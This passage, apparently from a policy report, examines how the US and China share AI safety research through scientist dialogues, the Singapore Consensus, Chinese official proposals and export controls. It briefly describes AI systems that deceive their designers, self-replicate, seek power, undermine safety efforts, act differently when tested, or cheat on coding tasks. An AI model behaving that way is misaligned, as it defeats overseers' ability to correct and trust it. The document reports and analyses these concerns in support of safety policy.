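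The redacted evidence was about capabilities, so Anthropic was not hiding an alignment method from China. The redaction affected OpenAI and British academics as much as DeepSeek. But outsiders need such evidence to judge how much time remains to solve alignment, and they now have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. Some knowledge relevant to safety is also a commercial secret, which limits American openness even without any policy towards China.

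Other kinds of disclosure have declined more widely. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led measure of how much developers reveal, fell from 58 to 40, according to Fudan University's analysis of the 2026 AI Index. Major developers now disclose less about their training data and the size of their models. This makes American results harder for Chinese alignment researchers to reproduce, since the weights are usually secret too.

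### Meetings and obstacles

Researchers can learn some of what the documents leave out by talking to each other. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed technical staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to safety. Maxwell, drawing on Politico, reports that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia recalled that American researchers mostly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

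Those questions are about intentions, and an American researcher cannot easily answer them from papers. There is no sign, however, that the visitors and OpenAI's staff traded unpublished methods. Americans also visit China. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, spoke at Concordia's forum in Shanghai in July, and scientists from both countries meet at the dialogues that produce joint statements.

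Companies are warier of officials. In July 2026 Chinese technology firms declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The advisers arrived while Washington was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. Before that dispute, the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

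American visa policy discourages Chinese researchers from travelling to the United States. A presidential proclamation in 2020 suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the merging of civilian and military technology. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, though President Trump talked that August about admitting 600,000 of them. The organisers of NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because of visa problems. Researchers can present their papers at a second site, but they miss most of the people they would have met at the first.

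The United States added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 and BAAI two months later. American export rules exempt published research, but giving either organisation unpublished technical details may require a licence. China has drafted its own export controls, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

Conference rules have led to open retaliation. In 2019 the IEEE, an engineering society based in America, barred employees of the sanctioned company Huawei from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within days after Chinese scientists protested. NeurIPS had a similar dispute in March 2026, when its organisers published rules excluding submissions from many institutions under American sanctions. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott, and the China Association for Science and Technology said it would stop paying for researchers to attend. The organisers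 soon limited the exclusion to a much shorter list of institutions. Here each side did respond to the other, as Keohane's definition of reciprocity requires, and the threat of losing Chinese participation helped keep the conference open.

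## What the scientist dialogues agreed and what knowledge they passed on

A Track 2 dialogue is a meeting of scientists or other experts who do not represent their governments. Because participants cannot bind their governments, they can discuss subjects that officials avoid, and governments can ignore the results without breaking a promise. R. David Edelman, a former White House adviser interviewed in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), has spent seven years in one such dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The best-documented series on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants have met five times since 2023 and issued a joint statement each time.

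### Invitations and signatures

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the IDAIS meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, a research group in Berkeley, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The organisers say on the IDAIS website that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The forum usually works with local partners, which have included three institutions that belong to CnAISDA. BAAI helped host the 2024 meeting in Beijing, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute helped host the one in Shanghai.

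The participants discuss risks for two to four days, then agree on and sign a text, which they have often presented to people with more power. After the Beijing meeting, they met senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). They met officials and executives again in Shanghai. Policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them in Venice. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the organisers describe no comparable session with American officials.

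Signatories speak only for themselves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, a similar document that Yao also signed, states the usual rule that a signatory's affiliation does not imply the institution's endorsement. The head of Zhipu could therefore sign a list of red lines without committing Zhipu to observe them. Signatories may not have to travel, either. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning Canadian computer scientist, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes a July 2025 trip as apparently his first to China.

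### Five statements on safety

The table draws on the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. It counts people by their institution at the time, or by nationality if the organisers list no institution, and leaves out the Safe AI Forum's staff. Most of the other signatories worked in Canada, Britain or Singapore.

| Meeting | American signatories | Chinese signatories |
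|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 6, including Russell and Dawn Song (Berkeley), Ed Felten (Princeton) and Max Tegmark (MIT) | 4: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) and HongJiang Zhang (BAAI) |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 4: Russell, Song, Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT) and Adam Gleave (FAR.AI) | 13, including Yao, Fu Ying, Yaodong Yang (Peking University), Zhang Peng (Zhipu) and Li Hang (ByteDance) |
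| Venice, September 2024 | 7, including Russell, Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins) and Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | 12, including Yao, Fu, Yang, Tang Jie (Zhipu) and Lu Chaochao (Shanghai AI Laboratory) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 8, including Russell, Bowman, Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) | 15, including Yao, Fu, Wei Kai (CAICT), Zhu Yibo (StepFun) and Xudong Pan (Fudan) |

The Oxford group met at Ditchley Park shortly before the Bletchley summit. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces the group's statement in English and Chinese. The English version describes AI safety as a global public good, "with advances in safety shared widely". No later statement endorses open sharing so plainly. The Chinese version calls safety a "common interest" (共同利益), but by the Venice meeting the Chinese text used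 公共产品, the economists' term for a public good. The Ditchley signatories also asked leading developers to devote at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) spending to safety.

In Beijing, the participants turned to what no AI system should do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits:

- **Replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
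- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

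Some of these limits are hard to apply. "Unduly" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, and the limit on deception would be difficult to test because a model that crossed it would look safe. The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the limits. They recommended supporting shared research through visiting-researcher programmes, conferences and workshops, where people can also pass on tacit know-how.

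The Venice group asked governments to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also proposes joint research on ways to verify safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states. It mentions independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Suppose a Chinese company says it tested a model and found it safe. If a trusted chip recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, an American inspector could confirm that the company had released the same model it tested, without seeing the weights.

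Verification suits rivals well because neither country would trust a device that only the other understood, so keeping the method secret would defeat its purpose. Dong, at Tsinghua, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, urging scientists in both countries to work out independent checks that don't expose weights or trade secrets. Verification would also give governments some of the visibility that tit-for-tat requires.

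The Venice participants wanted international funds to pay for this research, but published versions of their statement differ on the amount. In the text Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the funds would eventually equal a third of spending on AI R&D. The version ETO archived gives only "a significant fraction".

The Shanghai meeting focused on misalignment. Its statement cites evidence that some existing systems already tend to undermine their creators' safety efforts, whereas earlier statements, as Concordia AI notes, had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger. The signatories called for stricter safety checks by developers, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research on systems designed to be safe from the start.

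The fifth group met at the Royal Society in London in April 2026 and focused on attacks by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Russell and Bengio among the signatories. The signatories predicted that people with minimal capacity would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They wanted researchers to publish open-source tools for filtering dangerous biology out of training data, companies to exchange best practices, and the leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled attacks. But they also wanted to limit the most dangerous biological data and capabilities to vetted users, which is a narrower idea of sharing than "shared widely" and probably more realistic.

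The London text also differs slightly between languages. States should "commit to prevention efforts" in the English version, but in the official Chinese translation, printed in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they should commit to making those efforts together.

The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts do not make sharing safety research conditional on getting something in return. The Beijing and Venice groups did propose making a country's access to global markets conditional on meeting common safety standards. In Keohane's terms, the scientists favoured specific reciprocity for rules and diffuse reciprocity for knowledge.

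### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

IDAIS statements are a few pages long and mainly address governments. The Singapore Consensus is a much longer document about what researchers should study. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first edition in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by Singaporean officials. That edition divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

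The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed a conference in May 2026 and had contributors from 13 countries. It adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also identifies three urgent subjects: misuse, the safety of open-weight models, and systems that resist oversight or behave differently when they detect a test.

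Chinese experts helped run the project and contributed to it. Five of the 14 members of the 2026 steering committee worked in China: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, was also from Concordia. The listed contributors included staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, as well as from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None were from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu.

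The contributors argue that safety research is often in the interest of competing companies and countries alike, except where it involves sensitive intellectual property. They think rivals can agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn at "little to no competitive cost". The text gives several examples of what they could pool:

- filters that remove weapons-related material or child abuse images from training data
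- reports of serious cyber incidents involving AI
- screening of orders for synthetic DNA
- methods for making open-weight models safer

The claim about cost is convincing for these examples, because a filter for child abuse images gives its user no competitive advantage. It is less convincing for AI agents. The same document describes poor reliability and security as the main obstacles to companies adopting agents, and progress on them as a boost to innovation. A company that shared a good way to make agents reliable would therefore help its rivals sell a better product.

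The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a different purpose. It summarises existing evidence and, according to the Australian government's page on the report, makes no specific policy recommendations. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote it had full control of the content, according to Bengio's page on the report. Those named in the report include Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia. Their participation lets Chinese experts influence how policymakers elsewhere understand the evidence. But because the report is a synthesis, most of its findings were already public.

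### Goals, priorities and findings

The evidence is strongest for agreement on goals. Prominent scientists from both countries have signed five texts on keeping advanced AI under human control or preventing its misuse. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part in the Beijing dialogue, described "remarkable agreement" on safety. However, the organisers set out to bring together scientists who want to reduce extreme risks, so their agreement shows that the concern exists in both countries, but not how common it is in either.

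Agreement on research priorities is also well documented, since the Singapore Consensus lists its contributors and topics. But those topics (risk assessment, development, control and social resilience) cover nearly all of the field, so an American interpretability researcher and a Chinese specialist in agent security could both endorse the list without changing what they do. The 2026 edition sets clearer priorities by naming three urgent subjects, though it is too early to tell whether funders will follow them.

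There is much less evidence that scientists passed on technical findings at the meetings. At the Beijing dialogue, they told each other about their research agendas. At a Concordia forum in Shanghai, Dawn Song described recent work on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs, and then joined a roundtable with safety researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University, according to Concordia AI. Published papers had already covered activation steering. In March 2026, a delegation from the Safe AI Forum discussed safety with Yao and his colleagues at Tsinghua. These conversations may have helped some researchers with their work, but the public accounts don't identify a method that one side learned from the other.

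Confidentiality makes such transfers harder to detect. During the 2025 World AI Conference, for example, Concordia, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua and others held a workshop on early warning and crises under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. An engineer who used an idea from the workshop couldn't publicly credit the person who suggested it.

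The best candidate for a real transfer of knowledge is the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on the safety of AI agents. It draws on leading developers' accounts of their own practices, which companies often keep private, and organises them under ten principles. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and under "interruptibility", people can stop it while it is running. Some of this is long-standing computer security advice, but a small developer in either country can now read how larger ones apply it to agents without knowing anyone who works there.

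### A small circle

The same few people recur across these dialogues and documents. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Russell and Bengio have all signed all five IDAIS statements, sat on the steering committee in Singapore and worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scott Singer, who also contributed to the report, convenes Track 2 dialogues. Similar wording in these documents is therefore weak evidence that several groups reached the same view independently.

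Gardels, whose Berggruen Institute hosted the Venice meeting, argues that disinterested scientists can correct for the ambitions of companies and governments, but not everyone who signed is disinterested. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie are senior figures at Zhipu, Bowman works for Anthropic, and the organisers list Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. Their presence may make the statements more useful, because company staff can act on them, but it makes the group less independent.

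Governments do not necessarily share the scientists' priorities. Organisers of a 2026 United Nations meeting on AI governance collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The American delegate emphasised adoption and economic growth. The signatories may be fairly typical of experts who engage with AI governance but have little in common with the officials who would have to carry out their proposals.

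The Chinese participants seem to have closer government ties than the American ones. They include Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai, who runs the AI institute at CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. This makes the dialogues a better channel into Beijing than into Washington, even though the Americans represent some of the most influential safety research groups.

Sanctions may also have changed who attends. Three leaders of BAAI signed in Beijing and two in Venice, and Zhipu had one signatory at each. Nobody from either organization signed in Shanghai in July 2025, a few months after both were added to the Entity List. They could have dropped out for other reasons. Being listed does not always prevent participation in such projects, since Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus after seven years on the list.

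### Effects outside the meetings

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped found the dialogues, is quoted as saying that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as references for policies and regulations. He doesn't name a particular law in the quoted remark. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites both the Oxford and Beijing statements.

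The idea of red lines is easier to trace. In July 2024, four months after the Beijing meeting, Zhou Bowen proposed yellow and red lines for AI. The risk framework that his laboratory and Concordia published a year later covers self-replication, deception, cyberattacks and weapons, all of which appear in the Beijing statement. DeepSeek's release policy refers to the framework's red lines, which suggests that the idea passed from a scientists' meeting into company policy, though the framework was also modelled on Western companies' policies. Ideas may have moved in the other direction too. Two months after Zhou presented his yellow lines, the Venice group proposed early-warning thresholds much like them, and two researchers from his laboratory signed its statement.

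CAICT may be another case. Wei Kai, who runs its AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement on deception and loss of control in July 2025, and CAICT added both subjects to its tests in February 2026. CAICT might have made the change anyway, since Anthropic and others had published striking experiments on deception in the meantime, but Wei had already publicly endorsed the reason for it.

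In September 2025, at the start of the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and experts, including Hinton, called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (Semafor, 2025). The Shanghai group had used nearly the same phrase two months earlier. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States and China proposed incident reporting. The Venice group had asked for this two years earlier, but no public evidence connects the proposal to the scientists. The two countries' presidents ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

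The Oxford and Beijing statements both called for developers to spend a third of their R&D budgets on safety. This call has had no visible effect, and no leading company is known to have adopted the target. Meeting it would have cost companies far more than any of the other proposals.

Supporters often compare the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Gardels credits Pugwash with helping to achieve several arms control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The first conference took place in 1957, and governments signed the treaty in 1963. At that pace, IDAIS might not produce a similar result until 2029. The comparison is limited because Pugwash scientists wanted governments to restrain weapons they owned, whereas private companies build most advanced AI, so a treaty would have to cover those companies too.

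## How Chinese official proposals describe shared safety research

Since 2023, the Chinese government has repeatedly offered to share AI with the rest of the world. It mostly offers technology, training and infrastructure for poorer countries. Its proposals for sharing safety research are fewer, and they were more specific in 2025 than in 2026.

### From principles to a plan

Chinese President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In this short list of principles, China urged countries to share AI knowledge, release technology on open-source terms and test AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its closest reference to safety research was a call to "enhance our technological capacity for AI governance". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes this line as evidence that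 China wants to cooperate. But the initiative did not specify who would do the research or who would receive it.

Much of the initiative concerned countries' rights. China proposed that all countries, whatever their size or political system, should be free to develop AI, and that those supplying AI to others should respect their customers' sovereignty and laws. It also objected to exclusive blocs and to unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Xi announced the initiative a day after Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips. The timing may have been a coincidence, since he was speaking at a long-planned forum, but the controls had first been imposed a year earlier and were an obvious target of the objection to unilateral measures.

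The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, goes into much more detail on safety. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), its proposals include:

- shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would recognise
- a global framework for "threat information sharing"
- more spending on safety research, including interpretability
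- safety guidelines for open-source developers
- international exchanges of good practice

Mutual recognition of tests would probably be the hardest of these to achieve. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai finds that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons. An American regulator could accept this result only if both countries agreed on which questions to ask, how hard testers should try to defeat the model's safeguards, and what counts as useful help. Reaching that agreement would itself transfer know-how, because each side would have to explain why it trusts its own methods.

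*China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in Xinhua's translation, describes AI as "an international public good". The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 had applied the same term to AI safety. A country contributes to AI as a public good by giving others access to its models, but it contributes to AI safety as a public good by telling others how to make models safe. So Chinese open-weight models fit the government's description even when their developers publish no safety tests.

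Concordia AI doubted that the plan would have much practical effect. China had issued it under the conference's name instead of the central government's, and had not named an agency to carry it out. At the same conference, organisers released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments, signed by 22 Chinese companies. The update added a pledge to contribute to exchanges of "experiences and best practices" on managing risk. A website lists 43 common ways of meeting the commitments, but Concordia found the descriptions too generic to show what any one company does.

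### Xi's speech and the chair's statement

Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026. The full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), covers sharing and safety in separate passages. Xi called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in the passage on innovation and growth. In the passage on risk, he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", but he did not propose that countries share safety research. There he asked countries to act jointly only in opposing "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese objection to American technology controls.

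The aid Xi announced had little to do with alignment. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, set up AI application centres with six regional groups, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

Xi spoke more directly about losing control of AI than he had before. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically. She notes that "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It was not clear to her that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way foreign safety researchers do.

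Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, observes in the same collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing. She connects the change to the progress of Chinese models, which has made the risks seem less remote. The speech is therefore better evidence that Xi takes the risks seriously than that he wants to share ways of reducing them.

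The 15-point *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), reproduced by Jiemian, encourages countries to share research results and technical experience, but only "on the basis of sound intellectual property protection". A company could cite that condition to withhold almost anything. On safety, the statement calls for leading developers to add guardrails and proceed with prudence, and for AI agents' behaviour to be traceable. It also supports exchanging best practices through the United Nations and recognising one another's standards.

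The 2026 statement omits the shared testing platforms and the framework for threat information that were prominent in the 2025 plan. This may not signal a change of policy, because a chair's statement sums up a conference and has to suit many guests. Brookings reports that earlier that month CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, launched an initiative in Geneva inviting organisations worldwide to pool their resources for testing models. Joint testing was therefore still being proposed, though as a think tank's project rather than a main promise from the Chinese leadership.

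A more technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is mainly for developers and regulators inside China. A national standards committee published it in 2024, and a third version followed in September 2026. The first version called for a system for companies to report and share information about flaws, threats and accidents, and for more international cooperation on safety. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University, describes how the second version refined the framework's risk classification and technical measures. Foreign researchers can use the framework to learn which dangers Chinese authorities want developers to look for, even if no Chinese company sends them an incident report.

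### A world organisation based in Shanghai

China's most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, when its location was tentative and its timetable was unknown. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai, and the conference chair described it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI.

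WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries catch up. The chair's statement lists faster AI development and greater capacity for innovation, application and governance among the organization's aims, and respect for sovereignty among its principles. The statement doesn't mention joint safety research or testing. A government that struggles to regulate AI might learn a lot about safety from WAICO's training, but an alignment researcher at Berkeley would have much less reason to take part.

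*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) compares WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China began setting up in 2014 to lend to countries that needed roads and power stations. WAICO offers access to models instead of loans. A bank has to negotiate every loan, but anyone can already download Chinese open-weight models, so members received much of the benefit before WAICO existed. Non-members, including the United States, received it too, so WAICO has little to bargain with unless it adds something that is not already free.

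### An offer, a bid for influence or a protest

MIRI's memo presents these texts as a sincere offer. It collects several years of Chinese warnings, including a 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the United Nations called for humans to keep the ability to "press the stop button". At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" between countries. That so many officials repeat the concern suggests that at least some of them hold it. However, several of the memo's quotations come from scholars such as Yi Zeng, who do not speak for the government. MIRI also campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners. Most of the quotations are about rules and risks in general, and even if all of them are sincere, none contains a promise to give American researchers a test or a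 method.

In comments for DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin makes a similar argument approvingly. According to Cheung and Wang, he expects countries that adopt Chinese open models to accept the accompanying standards too, which he calls "using technology to carry rules" (以技术带规则).

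Xi's gifts fit this interpretation, since nearly all of them go to developing countries. Schaefer nevertheless doubts that WAICO will succeed unless a broader range of countries joins, because China's earlier attempts to build technology organisations have not done especially well. Yao Xu and colleagues describe the same policy more generously. They want cooperation to leave poorer countries with their own computing facilities, language models and safety tests, without making them newly dependent. The tests would be just as useful if China's motive were influence. If China gave Kenya a good test for dangerous advice along with a model, Kenyan officials could run it on American models too.

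The texts also argue against American technology controls. The 2023 initiative opposed unilateral measures, Xi attacked the overuse of national security, and the chair's statement asked countries to keep supply chains stable. China also has a practical reason to support open models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that releasing weights helps make up for this shortage, because developers elsewhere improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them.

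The objection to American controls explains why passages about chips and supply chains often appear beside passages about safety. It does not explain the 2025 plan's provisions on interpretability or mutually recognised tests, which would not get China more chips. The government probably has all three motives, and their relative strength may vary by ministry. American alignment researchers would find it more useful to know what Chinese institutions have actually shared.

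### Export controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed its own export controls. A draft from the commerce and science ministries would add 40 technologies to an existing catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban exports of 14 and allow companies to export the other 26 only if they met certain conditions.

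Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans include core technology from large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and from agents that serve national defence, central government work or critical information networks. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the revision was routine management and not directed at any country. But the analysts in the Global Times article justified it on grounds of national security, a concept Xi had just accused other countries of stretching too far.

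The draft was open for public comment until 15 November, with a final version to follow, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). However, a separate requirement to register some technology transfers in advance took effect the day the draft appeared, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

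It is unclear whether published research or safety work would be exempt from the proposed controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contained restricted technology, but would exempt access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send questions to a model that stays on its developer's computers.

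The API exemption protects a company's foreign sales better than it protects alignment research. An American customer could keep using a Chinese model without receiving its weights, but the work that traced emergent misalignment inside Qwen, for example, required them. A rule that pushed Chinese companies from open weights towards API access would therefore cut off one of the most useful things American alignment researchers get from China.

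In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. It is not clear that publishing a model would also exempt it from controls under the Chinese draft.

The proposed bans would probably affect little alignment research, since few foreign academics expect to study an agent built for the Chinese military. The restricted category is more of a concern. For example, Xiaomi's methods for stopping coding agents from cheating are safety measures, but the company also uses them to train a commercial agent. A cautious lawyer might advise engineers to leave such details out of a technical report until the government clarified the rule, even if officials never intended it to cover them.

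Chinese legal scholars had already discussed something similar for open models at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register basic open-source technology with a regulator, undergo a security assessment for the most advanced technology, and generally keep technology bearing on national security closed. Reuters reported in July that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. Cheung and Wang think some form of tiered control is likely. But Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stresses that export control usually doesn't mean a ban.

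### Promises and practice

China's record so far is mixed:

| Proposal or principle | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Shared safety testing (2025) | CAICT launched its initiative to pool testing resources, but usually reports its own results without naming the models |
| Sharing threat information (2025) | China and the United States agreed on an incident channel, without publishing its procedures |
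| More spending on safety research (2025) | Chinese researchers publish more papers, but independent ones still struggle to find money |
| Exchange of company practices (2025) | Most disclosures were generic until Tencent and DeepSeek published more in late 2026 |
| Open source (2023 onwards) | Companies have released many leading models, while the government has drafted export controls |
| Opposition to overusing national security (2026) | State media presented the draft controls as necessary for national security |

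China has shared most where openness also helps its companies, as with open-weight models, and less where it would expose weaknesses in Chinese products. CAICT, for example, would not need a treaty or a foreign partner to name the models it tests. Many of the better safety disclosures have come from companies and researchers. The government can take credit for allowing this work, but nothing suggests that its official proposals prompted it.

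American policy also does not include a plan to share safety research. At a Washington summit in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries issued a joint statement that favoured growth. That month, President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before release. Brookings notes that the order does not directly mention testing. American government evaluators test models under separate agreements with five companies, but neither the order nor those agreements commit the United States to share its methods with foreign governments.

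Beijing also rejected a proposal by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to slow frontier development. The rejection is consistent with what Chinese leaders had asked for that summer. Xi hoped that AI would gallop "with both speed and stability", and the chair's statement included a call for prudence by developers but not for a pause. China also has less to gain from a slowdown than the United States because it is behind, and freezing everyone's position would preserve the American lead.

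The American government has not agreed to slow down either. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the new US dialogue with China includes no such commitment. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Both governments can still share safety research while refusing to slow down. If anything, they have more use for each other's findings, since they have less time to make the same discoveries on their own.

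### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They met for a day and published separate accounts. The American side raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. No second round followed. That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The commitment was important, but it didn't require either country to explain how it tests or trains its models.

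Talks resumed in New York in September 2026. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led them, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) calls this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, which is why it could be a "first" despite the earlier talks in Geneva. On 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two countries would continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents.

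Trade officials are used to matching concessions. In the same negotiations, the two countries proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". The negotiations therefore suit specific reciprocity, such as one country describing how it tests a model for cyberattacks in return for a similar account from the other. But they also tie safety to the rest of the trade agenda. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thinks Washington may answer China's draft export controls with restrictions of its own, and such a dispute could easily disrupt talks about testing.

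Xinhua announced another round of the dialogue for November, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also expected a meeting by then. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

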